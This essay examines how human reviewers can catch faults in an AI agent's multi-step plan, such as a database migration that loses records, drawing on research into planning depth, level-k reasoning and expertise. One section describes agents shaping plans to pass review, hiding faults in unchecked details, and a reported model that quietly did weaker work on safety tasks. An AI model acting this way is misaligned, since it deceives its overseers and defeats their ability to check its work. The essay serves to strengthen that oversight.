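A reviewer's task is easier than a player's in some ways, because the reviewer follows one path that the agent has already chosen instead of searching many branches. The steps are written down in order, and no opponent is trying to spoil them. The fault in the database plan spans 31 steps, from decision 7 to decision 38, but 28 of the decisions in between are irrelevant. A reviewer who ignored those would have to look only three steps ahead, which is well within the range of the people in these studies.

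Reviewers have trouble recognizing when they need to look further ahead. In the gem puzzles, players knew that they had to collect every gem, and they could see from a dead end that their plan had failed. Eluchans and colleagues do not know how players chose the right search depth. They suggest that players may have assessed the whole grid at a glance, or started with a shallow search and deepened it until they found a solution. A reviewer who starts with a shallow check will stop too early if it finds nothing wrong, as would happen at each step of the database plan.

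Games also have complete and simple rules. A player knows exactly what placing a piece will do, whereas the shop owner may not know whether deleting a database also deletes the files attached to its records. Someone who misunderstands what a step does will carry that mistake into their predictions about later steps, however far ahead they look.

The reviewer must also think of branches that the plan does not mention. Some are choices the agent could have made, such as copying every customer's records. Others are things that could go wrong. If a fault makes the copying finish on day 8 instead of day 0, the agent may destroy the records of active customers as well, because the plan schedules the deletion for day 7 whether or not the copying is complete. A reviewer who only imagines the plan going as written will miss this.

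Having one solution may make it harder to think of others. Scherbakova and colleagues describe research on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with the first idea that comes to mind. In one study, chess players who had found a typical solution struggled to find a less obvious one, and intermediate players had more trouble than experts. Those players had found the first solution themselves, while a reviewer receives it from the agent, so the effect may differ in strength. But a reviewer who roughly works out their own approach before opening the plan will at least have something to compare it with.

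At any step, the reviewer can ask what else the agent could do and what happens if an earlier step is late or fails. Asking both questions at every step would be tedious in a plan with 40 decisions, so it is sensible to begin with the steps that delete or overwrite something.

### Writing down the state after each step

A plan normally lists actions, and the reader has to work out their results. The reviewer can write these results down as a table of states, which records what exists at each point. The table below lists the states for the database plan, assuming the agent finishes copying the active customers on day 0.

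| At the end of | New database | Old database | Old backups | Places that hold inactive customers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Active customers | All customers | All customers | 2 |
| Day 5 | Active customers | All customers | None | 1 |
| Day 7 | Active customers | None | None | 0 |
| Day 10 | Active customers | None | None | 0, and the invoice check needs them |

The last column shows the loss, because it reaches 0 before the invoice check.

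To fill in a row, the reviewer needs only the row above and whatever the agent does in between, so they never have to look more than one step ahead, which even newcomers to a game seem to manage. They don't have to remember earlier results or imagine all ten days at once. The number in the last column already combines the contents of the new database, the old database and the backups. Because the rows are in date order, the reviewer is less likely to confuse day 7 with day 10.

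The table also helps a reviewer who has not thought about the invoice check. An owner who sees the zero on day 7 can decide whether it is acceptable for the shop to have no record of these customers, even without having noticed decision 38.

A poor choice of columns can hide a problem. If the last column were "places that hold customer records", its count would never fall below one, because the new database always holds the active customers, and the plan would look safe. A useful rule is to give the part left out its own column whenever a step copies, keeps or deletes only part of something. Decision 7 copies only active customers, so the inactive ones need a column. The reviewer can add it at that point, before knowing why those customers will matter.

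None of the experiments on planning depth tested such a table, so the argument for using one is based on how it changes the task. The table takes time to write, and a wrong entry will carry over into the rows below. It also describes only one possible future, so to examine another, the reviewer has to change an entry and redo the later rows. If the copying were delayed until day 8, for instance, the row for day 7 would show that some active customers' records no longer exist anywhere.

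The same method can test a correction. If the agent deletes the old database on day 11 instead of day 7, the last column is 1 on day 10, and the invoice check can find the customer who owes the money. The column falls to 0 on day 11, so the owner still has to decide whether to copy the inactive customers' records before then.

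## Reasoning about an agent that anticipates the review

The loss in the database plan is an oversight, and a reviewer can find it by working through the steps. When an author has shaped a plan to pass the checks a reviewer is likely to make, the reviewer also has to think about the author.

Economists study this kind of thinking with games in which each player does best by predicting the others. Their standard model is level-k reasoning, in which a person at level k assumes that everyone else is at level k−1 and responds accordingly. People at level 0 do not think about the other players.

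### The guessing game

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to zero, the game's only equilibrium, where nobody could gain by switching.

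In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody chose zero. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth corresponded to level 3 or higher.

Two thirds of 36.7 is about 25, so the best guess was close to the level-2 choice. Someone who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps.

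The groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Guesses fell from round to round, but Nagel found no general increase in the depth of reasoning. The most common choice remained about two steps below the previous round's average. Most players who had missed the prize seemed to follow a simpler rule, aiming lower if their last guess had been too high and higher if too low.

### Allowing for a mixture of levels

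Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that people at level k expect others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, and judge the relative proportions of those levels correctly. This is more plausible than assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below oneself, but people in this model still overlook anyone who reasons as far as they do or further.

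The cognitive hierarchy model also assumes that the share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Each level's share is τ/k times that of the level below, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by citing the limits of working memory, since a person at level k has to work out what every lower level would do before choosing a response.

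The table compares the two models in the guessing game, with τ set to 1.5.

| Level | Share of people if τ = 1.5 | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |

The remaining 7 per cent are at level 4 or above. Guesses fall more slowly from level to level in the cognitive hierarchy model because even a level-3 player expects some people to choose at random.

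Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to 60 games of other kinds and obtained a median τ of 1.55. In guessing games, the estimated τ was about 1 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the guessing game, τ was about twice as high when the prize was $4 a person instead of $1, although only 14 people played for $4.

### The 11–20 game

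The guessing game requires some arithmetic, and people may stop reasoning early because they find it confusing. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to make each further step of reasoning easy. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

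The obvious request is 20, which guarantees the most money. A level-1 player undercuts it with 19, a level-2 player chooses 18, and a level-3 player chooses 17. The 108 economics students who played chose as follows:

| Request | Level | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9, if reasoned | 20% |

The students explained their choices afterwards. Almost all who chose 18 or 19, and 77 per cent of those who chose 17, described this kind of step-by-step undercutting. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one student described four steps of reasoning.

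Each step in this game also costs a shekel, which might explain why people stop. Arad and Rubinstein therefore tried a version in which every number from 11 to 19 guaranteed 17 shekels. The 53 people who played it took no more steps than players of the original game: 40 per cent chose 19, 21 per cent chose 18 and only 9 per cent chose 17.

### Reading levels from messages and beliefs

All these studies infer reasoning mainly from a number, and the same number can have different causes. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put 72 people into teams of two. Before seeing anything from their teammate, each person suggested a choice and wrote a message arguing for it. The computer might carry out the teammate's decision instead of their own, so they had a reason to explain their thinking properly.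 Research assistants then judged the lowest and highest levels of reasoning each message could support.

In the guessing game, the suggested numbers averaged 36.6, almost the same as in Nagel's experiment three decades earlier. No message clearly required more than two steps of reasoning.

The same people played a variant of the 11–20 game in which the numbers were in a row of boxes, with 20 at the right end and 19 at the left. A player won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's, so someone who started from 20 would need nine steps of reasoning to reach 19. Many people chose 19 anyway. Of the 47 who suggested 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff, so choosing 19 often reflected caution, even though it looked like very deep reasoning.

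Players' choices in the two games were uncorrelated. The levels inferred from their messages were weakly correlated (about 0.26), but not significantly so at the 5 per cent threshold. Someone's level in one game is therefore at best a rough guide to their level in another.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain at the other's expense by defecting. They asked 394 students to choose a complete strategy for a series of rounds, such as "always defect" or "copy what the other player did last", and to estimate how many others would choose each strategy. The estimates matter because two people may both choose "always defect" with different expectations, one expecting opponents to choose at random and the other expecting them to always defect.

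In the first game, 15 per cent of the students fitted only level 1 and 20 per cent only level 2. By the 25th game, the figures were 8 and 33 per cent. The rest fitted both levels or neither, and the researchers did not test for higher levels.

Among students who fitted just one of the levels, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect, with the chance of being at level 2 rising by 22 points between the first and last games.

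### A limit of ability or a belief about others

A person who stops after two steps may be unable to take a third, or may see the third step and doubt that anyone else will get that far. Arad and Rubinstein favour the second explanation, inferring that people stop at level 3 because they do not expect others to go beyond level 2. In Nagel's game, such doubts would have been justified.

They also suggest that the cause may lie in ordinary thought, where most people cannot follow a sentence of the form "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks that A is doing something." But the 11–20 game doesn't require players to keep such a sentence in mind. A player can work out that level 0 picks 20, then that level 1 picks 19, then that level 2 picks 18, and needs to remember only the latest number.

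*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) combines the two explanations. In its model, people act as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. The benefit depends on the stakes, and the effort depends on how skilled they are at such games. Their choice then depends on both their own depth of reasoning and how far they think their opponent has reasoned. A skilled player who faces a beginner may therefore choose like someone at level 1.

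Alaoui and Penta tested the model by varying the stakes and what players believed about their opponents. According to *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, the experiment confirmed that higher stakes lead people to take more steps of reasoning. When the stakes rise for everyone, though, the reason is somewhat ambiguous, because players may think harder themselves or may expect their opponents to think harder.

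*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that beliefs alone can change behaviour. The model holds each player's ability and payoffs fixed and varies only which other players each one sees. Players who mainly see others close to their own level act as if the whole population reasons more deeply than it does. The paper tests this in simulations, not with people.

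The best evidence for a limit of ability comes from the dirty faces game. Two players can each see whether the other's face is dirty but cannot see their own, and both are told that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face knows immediately that their own is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face has to wait. If the other player does not speak up immediately, they must also have seen a dirty face.

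Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports that around half of the participants in two earlier experiments could not manage even two steps of such reasoning. Lin also cites an experiment in which people still failed against fully rational robots. If those participants believed what the researchers told them about the robots, doubt about the other player's rationality is a poor explanation for their failure. Other studies that Lin cites link failure to lower cognitive ability.

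Economists also study higher-order rationality. A person has first-order rationality if they choose sensibly given their beliefs, second-order if they also believe that others do so, and third-order if they also believe that others believe this. Unlike a person's level in the level-k model, their order of rationality does not depend on an assumption about what a level-0 player does. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Kneeland (2015) for identifying this order directly. Even with a direct measure, it may be unclear whether a person who lacks a belief in others' rationality never considered it or considered and rejected it.

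How many steps ahead people reason seems to depend on both their ability and their beliefs about their opponents, so a measured level shows only how far someone went in one game against particular opponents. These experiments don't show that a reviewer cannot think more than two or three steps into an author's reasoning. The more likely problem is that a reviewer who assumes the agent is trying to help will see no reason to consider how it anticipates the review.

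### When a plan is written to pass review

Level-k reasoning concerns beliefs about other minds, not planning depth, which is how many steps of a plan a person can follow. A reviewer could trace all 40 decisions in the database plan and find the loss without ever thinking about the agent's motives. Another reviewer who is highly suspicious of the agent might still lose track of the backups by decision 18.

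Training is one way an agent can come to anticipate the review. If a company rewards an agent for plans that people approve, and those people mostly read the summary, training will favour plans with convincing summaries whether or not the details are sound. This can happen without the agent modelling what the reviewer thinks.

An agent may also have aims that conflict with its instructions and write the plan to hide those aims from the reviewer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing this.

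Language models can already predict some human choices in games. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave GPT-4o instructions describing different levels of reasoning and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched people's choices in the 11–20 game. On 1,500 new games, GPT-4o with this mixture assigned, on average, 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the cognitive hierarchy model did. Predicting what one reviewer will check is harder than predicting how a crowd will play a short game, but a reviewer's habits may be quite regular, and an agent that submits many plans could have many chances to learn them.

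### Why random checks help

Suppose the shop's agent presents its 40 decisions with a one-page summary, and four of the decisions contain careless work, such as a copy that nobody verifies. The reasoning might go as follows:

- **Level 0:** The owner reads the summary and approves the plan if it sounds sensible.
- **Level 1:** The agent produces a plan suited to that owner, with a polished summary and the careless work in the details.
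- **Level 2:** The owner expects the summary to look good whatever the plan is like, so they pick eight of the 40 decisions at random and check those in full.

If the owner always checked the first eight decisions instead, a level-3 author could take care over those and be careless in the other 32. The owner could respond by checking later decisions, the author could adapt again, and so on. Few people in the experiments reasoned beyond three levels, so an owner who tried to outguess the author might well fall behind.

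Random selection makes further reasoning unnecessary. Every decision in the plan has a one in five chance of being among the eight, so the author has no safer place to hide a fault, even if it knows exactly how the owner selects them. It can lower the chance of discovery only by including fewer faults. The owner's chance of opening at least one faulty decision is 20 per cent if the plan contains one, 61 per cent if it contains four, and 86 per cent if it contains eight.

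The 11–20 game has a similar solution. An opponent can undercut any predictable request, so the equilibrium is to choose at random, asking for 20 shekels 5 per cent of the time, 19 shekels 10 per cent of the time, and so on down to 15. Against someone who does this, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average and lower requests earn less, so an opponent gains nothing by reasoning more levels ahead.

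The method works only if the author cannot predict or influence the selection. The owner should draw the numbers after the plan is final, using dice or a random number generator, because numbers a person picks "at random" may follow a pattern. It also makes sense to check the most dangerous steps every time and sample from the rest. The author may then take special care over steps such as the deletion at decision 33, which is what the owner wants. The reviewer must also recognise the fault after opening a faulty decision, and the owner can test this with seeded errors.

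Checking single decisions at random is a poor way to find faults that lie in a combination. Decisions 7, 18, 33 and 38 each look reasonable alone, and the chance that a random eight will include all of them is less than one in a thousand. The owner can do much better by tracing what each selected decision depends on and what later depends on it, because the chance that the eight will include at least one of those four is 61 per cent. From decision 7, for example, the owner would ask where the inactive customers' records remain and what happens to them next, which leads to the backups and the old database.

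## Choosing reviewers who know the domain

The owner has to think to ask where the inactive customers' records are to get from decision 7 to the backups and the old database. Someone who has moved databases before is more likely to ask. Experience also lets people take in more of their field's material at once, because they have learned bigger chunks. These are good reasons to give a plan to an expert, but most of the advantage applies only in the expert's own field, and familiarity can lead an expert to pass over a step that deserves a second look.

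### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Much of the research on experts' memory began with chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) compared a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

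The master therefore didn't have a larger memory in general. To find out what the players were remembering, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as the players put them down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were much less related. They treated each quick run of pieces as a chunk. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or the pieces around a castled king.

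Three players are a very small sample, and later work corrected the result for random positions. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled random positions better than the weakest in all except Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures chess skill, recall about five more pieces from a real position but only one more from a random position. Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage to stronger players knowing more patterns, a few of which turn up by chance even on a shuffled board.

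The same is true outside chess. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 28 samples totaling 903 people. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with memory for shuffled material, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. For computer programs with their lines in random order, the correlation was 0.36.

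### Storing more than a few chunks

Chunks explain why a master remembers more pieces, but not why the memory lasts. If the master kept a few chunks in working memory, a distraction should erase them. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) describes an experiment in which Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, sometimes while doing another task. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent.

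Players can also remember several boards at once. In Gobet and Simon's *Templates in chess memory* (1996), players saw up to five positions for five seconds each and recalled more pieces than chunks alone would allow. One master practised until he could reproduce nine boards with over 70 per cent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

Gobet and Simon proposed that experts turn the patterns they meet most often into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as a common arrangement of chess pieces, and slots for details that vary, such as where a particular piece stands or what plan suits the position. They assumed that learning a new pattern takes about eight seconds but filling a slot takes one second or less. A slot can also have a default value, which the expert assumes when there is no other information.

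"Move a database" could plausibly be a template for a database administrator. Its core would be to copy the data, switch to the new system and retire the old one, and its slots would hold the dates and the choice of records.

Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, paid a student with an average memory to practise repeating random digits that were read aloud at one per second. Over two years and more than 250 hours, his span rose from seven digits to about 80. On the fourth day, he said he had reached his limit. The next day, he began to think of the digits as running times, since he was a good long-distance runner. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned numbers that could not be times into ages or dates.

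Running times alone would not have been enough, because seven groups of four digits make only 28, as Chase and Ericsson (1979) point out in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*. The student also developed a retrieval structure, a set of places in long-term memory to which he could attach each group. He decided how to divide each list before hearing it, and as the lists grew, he arranged the groups into larger groups. Another participant turned digits into dates and times of day but grouped them as she went, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits. A second runner learned the student's system and, after about 75 hours, was ahead of the student at the same stage. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two more young adults with average spans trained on lists of 80 to 90 digits using methods based on the same theory.

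Even so, the student's working memory does not seem to have grown. He never put more than five digits into one code, and he settled on at most four groups at each level of the structure. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months, his span dropped back to about six consonants.

Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) extended these ideas into a theory of long-term working memory. As Gobet explains it, experts store the results of each stage of their thinking in long-term memory, along with cues for retrieving them quickly. The cues can come from a retrieval structure or from links to what the expert already knows. Ericsson and Kintsch applied the theory to mental arithmetic, medicine and reading as well as chess.

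Gobet considers the theory too vague about what these structures are and how long they take to use. If chess players stored each piece separately on a mental board, they would have to place one about every 0.16 seconds, while the other experts in this research needed at least a second per item. Recognising whole groups of pieces better explains this speed.

This disagreement matters less to a reviewer than the difference between the two participants who invented their own codes. Both codes were clever, but only the student knew in advance where each group would go. A reviewer can prepare similarly by writing down a few headings before opening the plan, such as what the agent copies, who uses it later and when the last copy disappears. Nobody in these studies tried this with a plan, but it takes little effort.

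### How narrow the advantage is

*The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (Corbett, Tangen and colleagues, 2024) compared 44 police fingerprint examiners with 44 novices of similar age and education. Each participant studied a crime-scene print for 30 seconds, then looked for a print of the same finger among ten prints from the same person. The examiners chose correctly 76 per cent of the time and the novices 41 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

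The study tested examiners only on fingerprints, so it cannot show that their advantage is limited to fingerprints. Corbett and colleagues rely on older research across several fields to support that claim. The student who could remember 80 digits but only six consonants is a more direct example of an advantage limited to one kind of material.

The examiners in the first experiment had an average of 15 years of experience, but experience had no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.01). In a second experiment with 30 examiners, the correlation was 0.32, not statistically significant. The test may have been too coarse to separate good examiners from very good ones, or examiners may reach their best fairly early in their careers. Either way, seniority alone is a weak reason to prefer one qualified reviewer over another.

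Chess players may be an exception to the rule that expertise stays narrow. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, gave 25 strong players and 25 psychology students the Tower of London puzzle. The solver must work out a series of moves that takes balls on three pegs from one arrangement to another. The chess players solved 97.6 per cent of the problems and the students 72 per cent.

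The researchers had expected a large difference, because the puzzle and chess both require imagining a sequence of moves. They could not tell whether chess had improved the players' planning or good planners are more likely to take up chess. The chess players may also have tried harder. An earlier study with weaker players limited thinking time and found no significant difference on the same puzzle.

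Someone who is good at planning in general may therefore be better than average at following a plan's steps, but they may still not know that a customer can owe money for years after their last purchase. I shouldn't expect a grandmaster to replace a bookkeeper in reviewing the database plan.

### How a familiar pattern can mislead

Recognising a pattern also brings to mind what usually comes next. In chess, this is often a good move but not always the best one, and the Einstellung effect can make a player stick with it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied the effect using positions in which the first move that came to mind was not the best. According to Campitelli and colleagues, chess players sometimes chose the familiar move, but they could also resist it and find the better one. Experts had less trouble than intermediate players, so more knowledge seems both to contribute to the effect and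 to help people overcome it.

A reviewer may have less reason than a chess player to resist the first idea that fits. The chess player knows that a better move may exist and is trying to find it. An administrator who thinks "this is an ordinary database move" already has an explanation that makes sense of the plan, and may see no need to look for another.

Experts also fill gaps with what they expect. Chase and Simon noticed that after players had placed the groups they remembered well, they often seemed to work out where the remaining pieces ought to be. The master did this more than the others. This is sensible because setting out a typical position from master games puts more than 44 per cent of the pieces on the right squares. The default values in a template would fill gaps in the same way. In the database plan, an administrator might read decision 7 quickly and later remember it as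 a full copy, because moving a database usually means moving all of it.

An administrator who is sure that the agent copied everything has no reason to scroll back and check.

There is some evidence in the other direction. Corbett and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists remembered breast scans with abnormalities better than normal ones, while novices did slightly better with the normal scans. A departure from normal can be striking to someone who knows what normal looks like, so an expert who reads an unusual step properly is well placed to notice it. The greater risk is that the expert skims a flawed step because it looks routine, or overlooks one that the agent left out, since a missing step gives the reviewer nothing to look at.

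### Whether an agent's plan fits the expert's chunks

An expert can read a plan in large units if it follows the field's standard procedures. A plan that jumps between unrelated tasks is more like a chessboard with randomly placed pieces, which experts remember only slightly better than novices do.

Chase and Simon's chess master complained that some real positions looked "unreasonable" and that others stopped in the middle of an exchange of pieces. On a new set of positions without exchanges in progress, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent and the beginner's from 18 to 33 per cent, so the new set may have been easier for everyone. An administrator may find it similarly hard to take in the middle of a database move, when some records are in one system and some in the other.

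The way a plan is displayed may matter as well. *Are the Advantages of Chess Expertise on Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Capacity Domain Specific or Domain General?* (2022) concludes that seeing a chessboard is an essential part of chess players' working memory advantage, which might extend to other objects shown on the board. If something similar holds for plans, an administrator may review a plan better in a layout they use at work than in an unfamiliar one.

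The database plan presents a different problem because it looks routine. Copying the data, letting old backups expire and deleting the old system are all normal steps in a move, in the usual order. The plan departs from good practice only in what it copies and how soon it destroys the rest. Reviewers would probably read an obviously strange plan more slowly and carefully.

An expert can find such departures by first outlining their own approach and then comparing it with the agent's plan. An administrator's outline might include "copy all customers" and "keep the backups until the final checks are done", and decisions 7 and 18 would both conflict with it. The comparison also reveals missing steps, which are easy to overlook when reading the plan alone.

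### What two experts would see in the database plan

A database administrator could read decisions 7, 18 and 33 as one unit, "move the customers and retire the old system". This would hide the condition in decision 7 and the dates in the other two. Decision 38 would fall outside the unit, because checking invoices is not the administrator's job. A billing specialist would group the plan differently. The table gives a plausible reading by each reviewer.

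| Decision | Database administrator | Billing specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 7: copy only customers active in the past 24 months | A common way to keep a new database small | Some of the others still owe money |
| 18: let the old backups expire on day 5 | Routine clean-up | A technical detail |
| 33: delete the old database on day 7 | The normal end of a move | A technical detail, since there must be a copy somewhere |
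| 38: check unpaid invoices on day 10 | A job for the accounts team | Needs the name and address of everyone who owes money |

The billing specialist is more likely to object to decision 7, but might accept it in the belief that the old records still exist in a backup. The administrator knows that no backup will remain, but might assume that nobody needs the records. If they review the plan separately and each checks only the part they understand, both could approve it.

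The billing specialist and the administrator would find the loss if they shared what they know. The specialist knows that the invoice check needs records of customers who last bought something three years ago, and the administrator knows that the last copy of those records disappears on day 7. The conversation would take perhaps a minute, but something has to prompt them to talk about the same records.

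### Deciding between one reviewer and two

To decide how many reviewers a plan needs, the person organising the review can use the list of live values, writing beside each one who would know whether it is right and who would know whether a later step needs it. If the same person can answer both questions for every value, one reviewer is probably enough. For example, the plan to rename photographs needs only someone who knows the photographs.

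In the database plan, an administrator knows where the inactive customers' records are after decision 7, while a billing specialist knows that decision 38 will need them. When a value passes from one area of expertise to another like this, and a mistake would be hard to reverse, a second reviewer is worth the extra time. Both reviewers should look at the steps where the value is set and where it is used, instead of dividing the plan between them by subject.

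A second administrator would probably add less, because two people with the same training are likely to have learned similar patterns and may skim the same steps. A colleague from the same field is more useful when the doubt is technical, such as whether deleting the old database also deletes the files attached to its records.

Within each field, it makes sense to choose someone who has recently done the kind of work in the plan over someone with a longer career in a related job. If the task is new to everyone, there may be no expert whose chunks fit it, and the reviewers will have to work through the steps one at a time, using a table of states.

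A small shop may be able to afford only one outside reviewer. For this plan, the administrator is the better choice, because the deletion on day 7 can't be undone and the owner probably won't know whether another copy exists. Before approving the plan, the administrator should ask whoever sends the invoices which customers' records they will still need after day 7.

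## Splitting a plan into parts that can be judged separately

The administrator and whoever sends the invoices need to discuss only a few of the plan's 40 decisions. A reviewer who sorted a plan into small groups of decisions like this beforehand could judge each group without keeping the rest in mind. Whether that is safe depends on where they divide the plan and how they handle the connections between the parts.

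Psychologists use the term segmentation for breaking one judgement into smaller ones made in turn. *Planning Following Stroke* shows when it works, using a version of the Tower of London puzzle with four coloured disks on three poles. At the start, yellow lies on white on the left pole, blue lies on black on the right pole, and the middle pole is empty. To get black on top of blue in the middle, the solver moves blue there and then black, and can consider each move separately. To stack all four disks on the right with yellow at the top, the solver has to move yellow out of the way before moving white. Where yellow should wait depends on where white is going, so the solver has to plan the two moves together. The researchers gave both kinds of puzzle to 83 adults, about half of whom had had a stroke. The number of variables in a puzzle's most complex step was a good indicator of how hard people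 found it.

Most pairs of decisions in a plan can be judged independently. For example, the owner can judge the wording of the email to customers separately from the date of the deletion. The copying rule in decision 7 and the deletion in decision 33 are connected. The owner can still judge them one at a time, but only by remembering, when judging the deletion, that the inactive customers' records exist only in the old system. Segmentation therefore works when the reviewer can briefly state what they need to remember from one judgement to make the next.

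### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave a general account of which complicated things people can understand in pieces. He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

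Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a longer period, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. In a table showing how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, all the large numbers would fall into square blocks, one for each room.

The same kind of table can represent a plan, with a row and a column for each decision and a mark wherever one decision depends on another. If reordering the decisions puts nearly all the marks into a few blocks, those blocks are good parts to review separately.

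Simon also explains what people lose when they describe something in parts. An outline can show how its main headings relate to each other and how the details under each heading relate. Information about how a detail under one heading relates to a detail under another "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost". For example, an outline of the database plan might have the headings "copy the customers", "retire the old system" and "check the accounts". It would not show the link between the 24-month rule under the first heading and the unpaid invoices under the third.

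The comparison with heat fails here, because a single link between two decisions can cause the shop to lose its records. A small flow of heat between two rooms has only a small effect, so ignoring it for a while does little harm. Cutting a plan where few dependencies cross leaves a reviewer fewer links to examine, but the remaining ones can still be important.

Dividing a plan also reduces the work lost to interruptions, which Simon illustrates with two watchmakers. Both make watches with 1,000 parts. One has to start over whenever the phone rings, while the other builds stable groups of ten and loses only the unfinished group. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long. An interrupted reviewer loses far less than the first watchmaker, but one who has written down a conclusion for each finished part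 has to reread only the current part.

### Where people naturally divide a task

People divide tasks all the time, and Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) argue in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. Someone who has never walked from work to the post office might first head for the café they visit every morning, because the route from there is simpler to work out, even if the detour adds a few steps. The researchers' model scores a subgoal by adding the number of steps in the route to the time spent searching for that route. The best subgoals keep this total lowest on average across all the trips a person might make.

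To test the model, 806 people each learned one of 30 maps of eight connected places. While travelling, they could see only the paths leading from where they were. The researchers then named a start and a destination and asked which place the person would visit along the way. The best predictor of the answers was how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. Two theories that first divide the map into regions predicted the answers less well. People who tended to go without a subgoal took somewhat longer routes (a correlation of 0.29), although this does not show that subgoals made the others more efficient.

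People therefore seem to break a journey at the junctions that many routes share. This is safe on a map, because a traveller who has reached the café can forget how they got there. Most later steps in the database plan likewise start from "the new system is running", but the shop can reach that point having copied all of its customer records or only some of them, and the difference matters on day 10. A reviewer who pauses there has to write down what the new system contains as well as that it is running.

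### Reading a process in pieces

Researchers who study business processes have tested whether splitting up a large diagram helps readers. The diagrams show the steps of a process, such as unloading a container, with arrows and symbols for the order and the conditions. Designers often move some steps into sub-processes, which readers open separately. This hides detail that a reader does not need, but a reader whose question involves two sub-processes has to move between them and remember what was in one while looking at the other.

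Research on splitting business process models into parts has had mixed results. *On the usefulness of subprocesses in business process models* reviewed earlier work and found neither solid evidence that splitting helps nor clear criteria for where to split. Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups*, describe an experiment in which Reijers and Mendling asked 28 consultants about two real processes. Splitting made no significant difference for one process and helped with the other, which had more sub-processes. They also describe an experiment by Zugal and colleagues in which nine people answered about as many questions correctly with split diagrams as with whole ones.

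Turetken and colleagues ran a larger test with 60 employees of a company and 140 graduate students. Each participant answered nine questions about each of two large diagrams. Some saw a diagram whole, some saw it whole with outlines around related steps, and some saw the sub-processes on separate pages or screens. The average scores were 5.6, 5.5 and 5.2 out of nine, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

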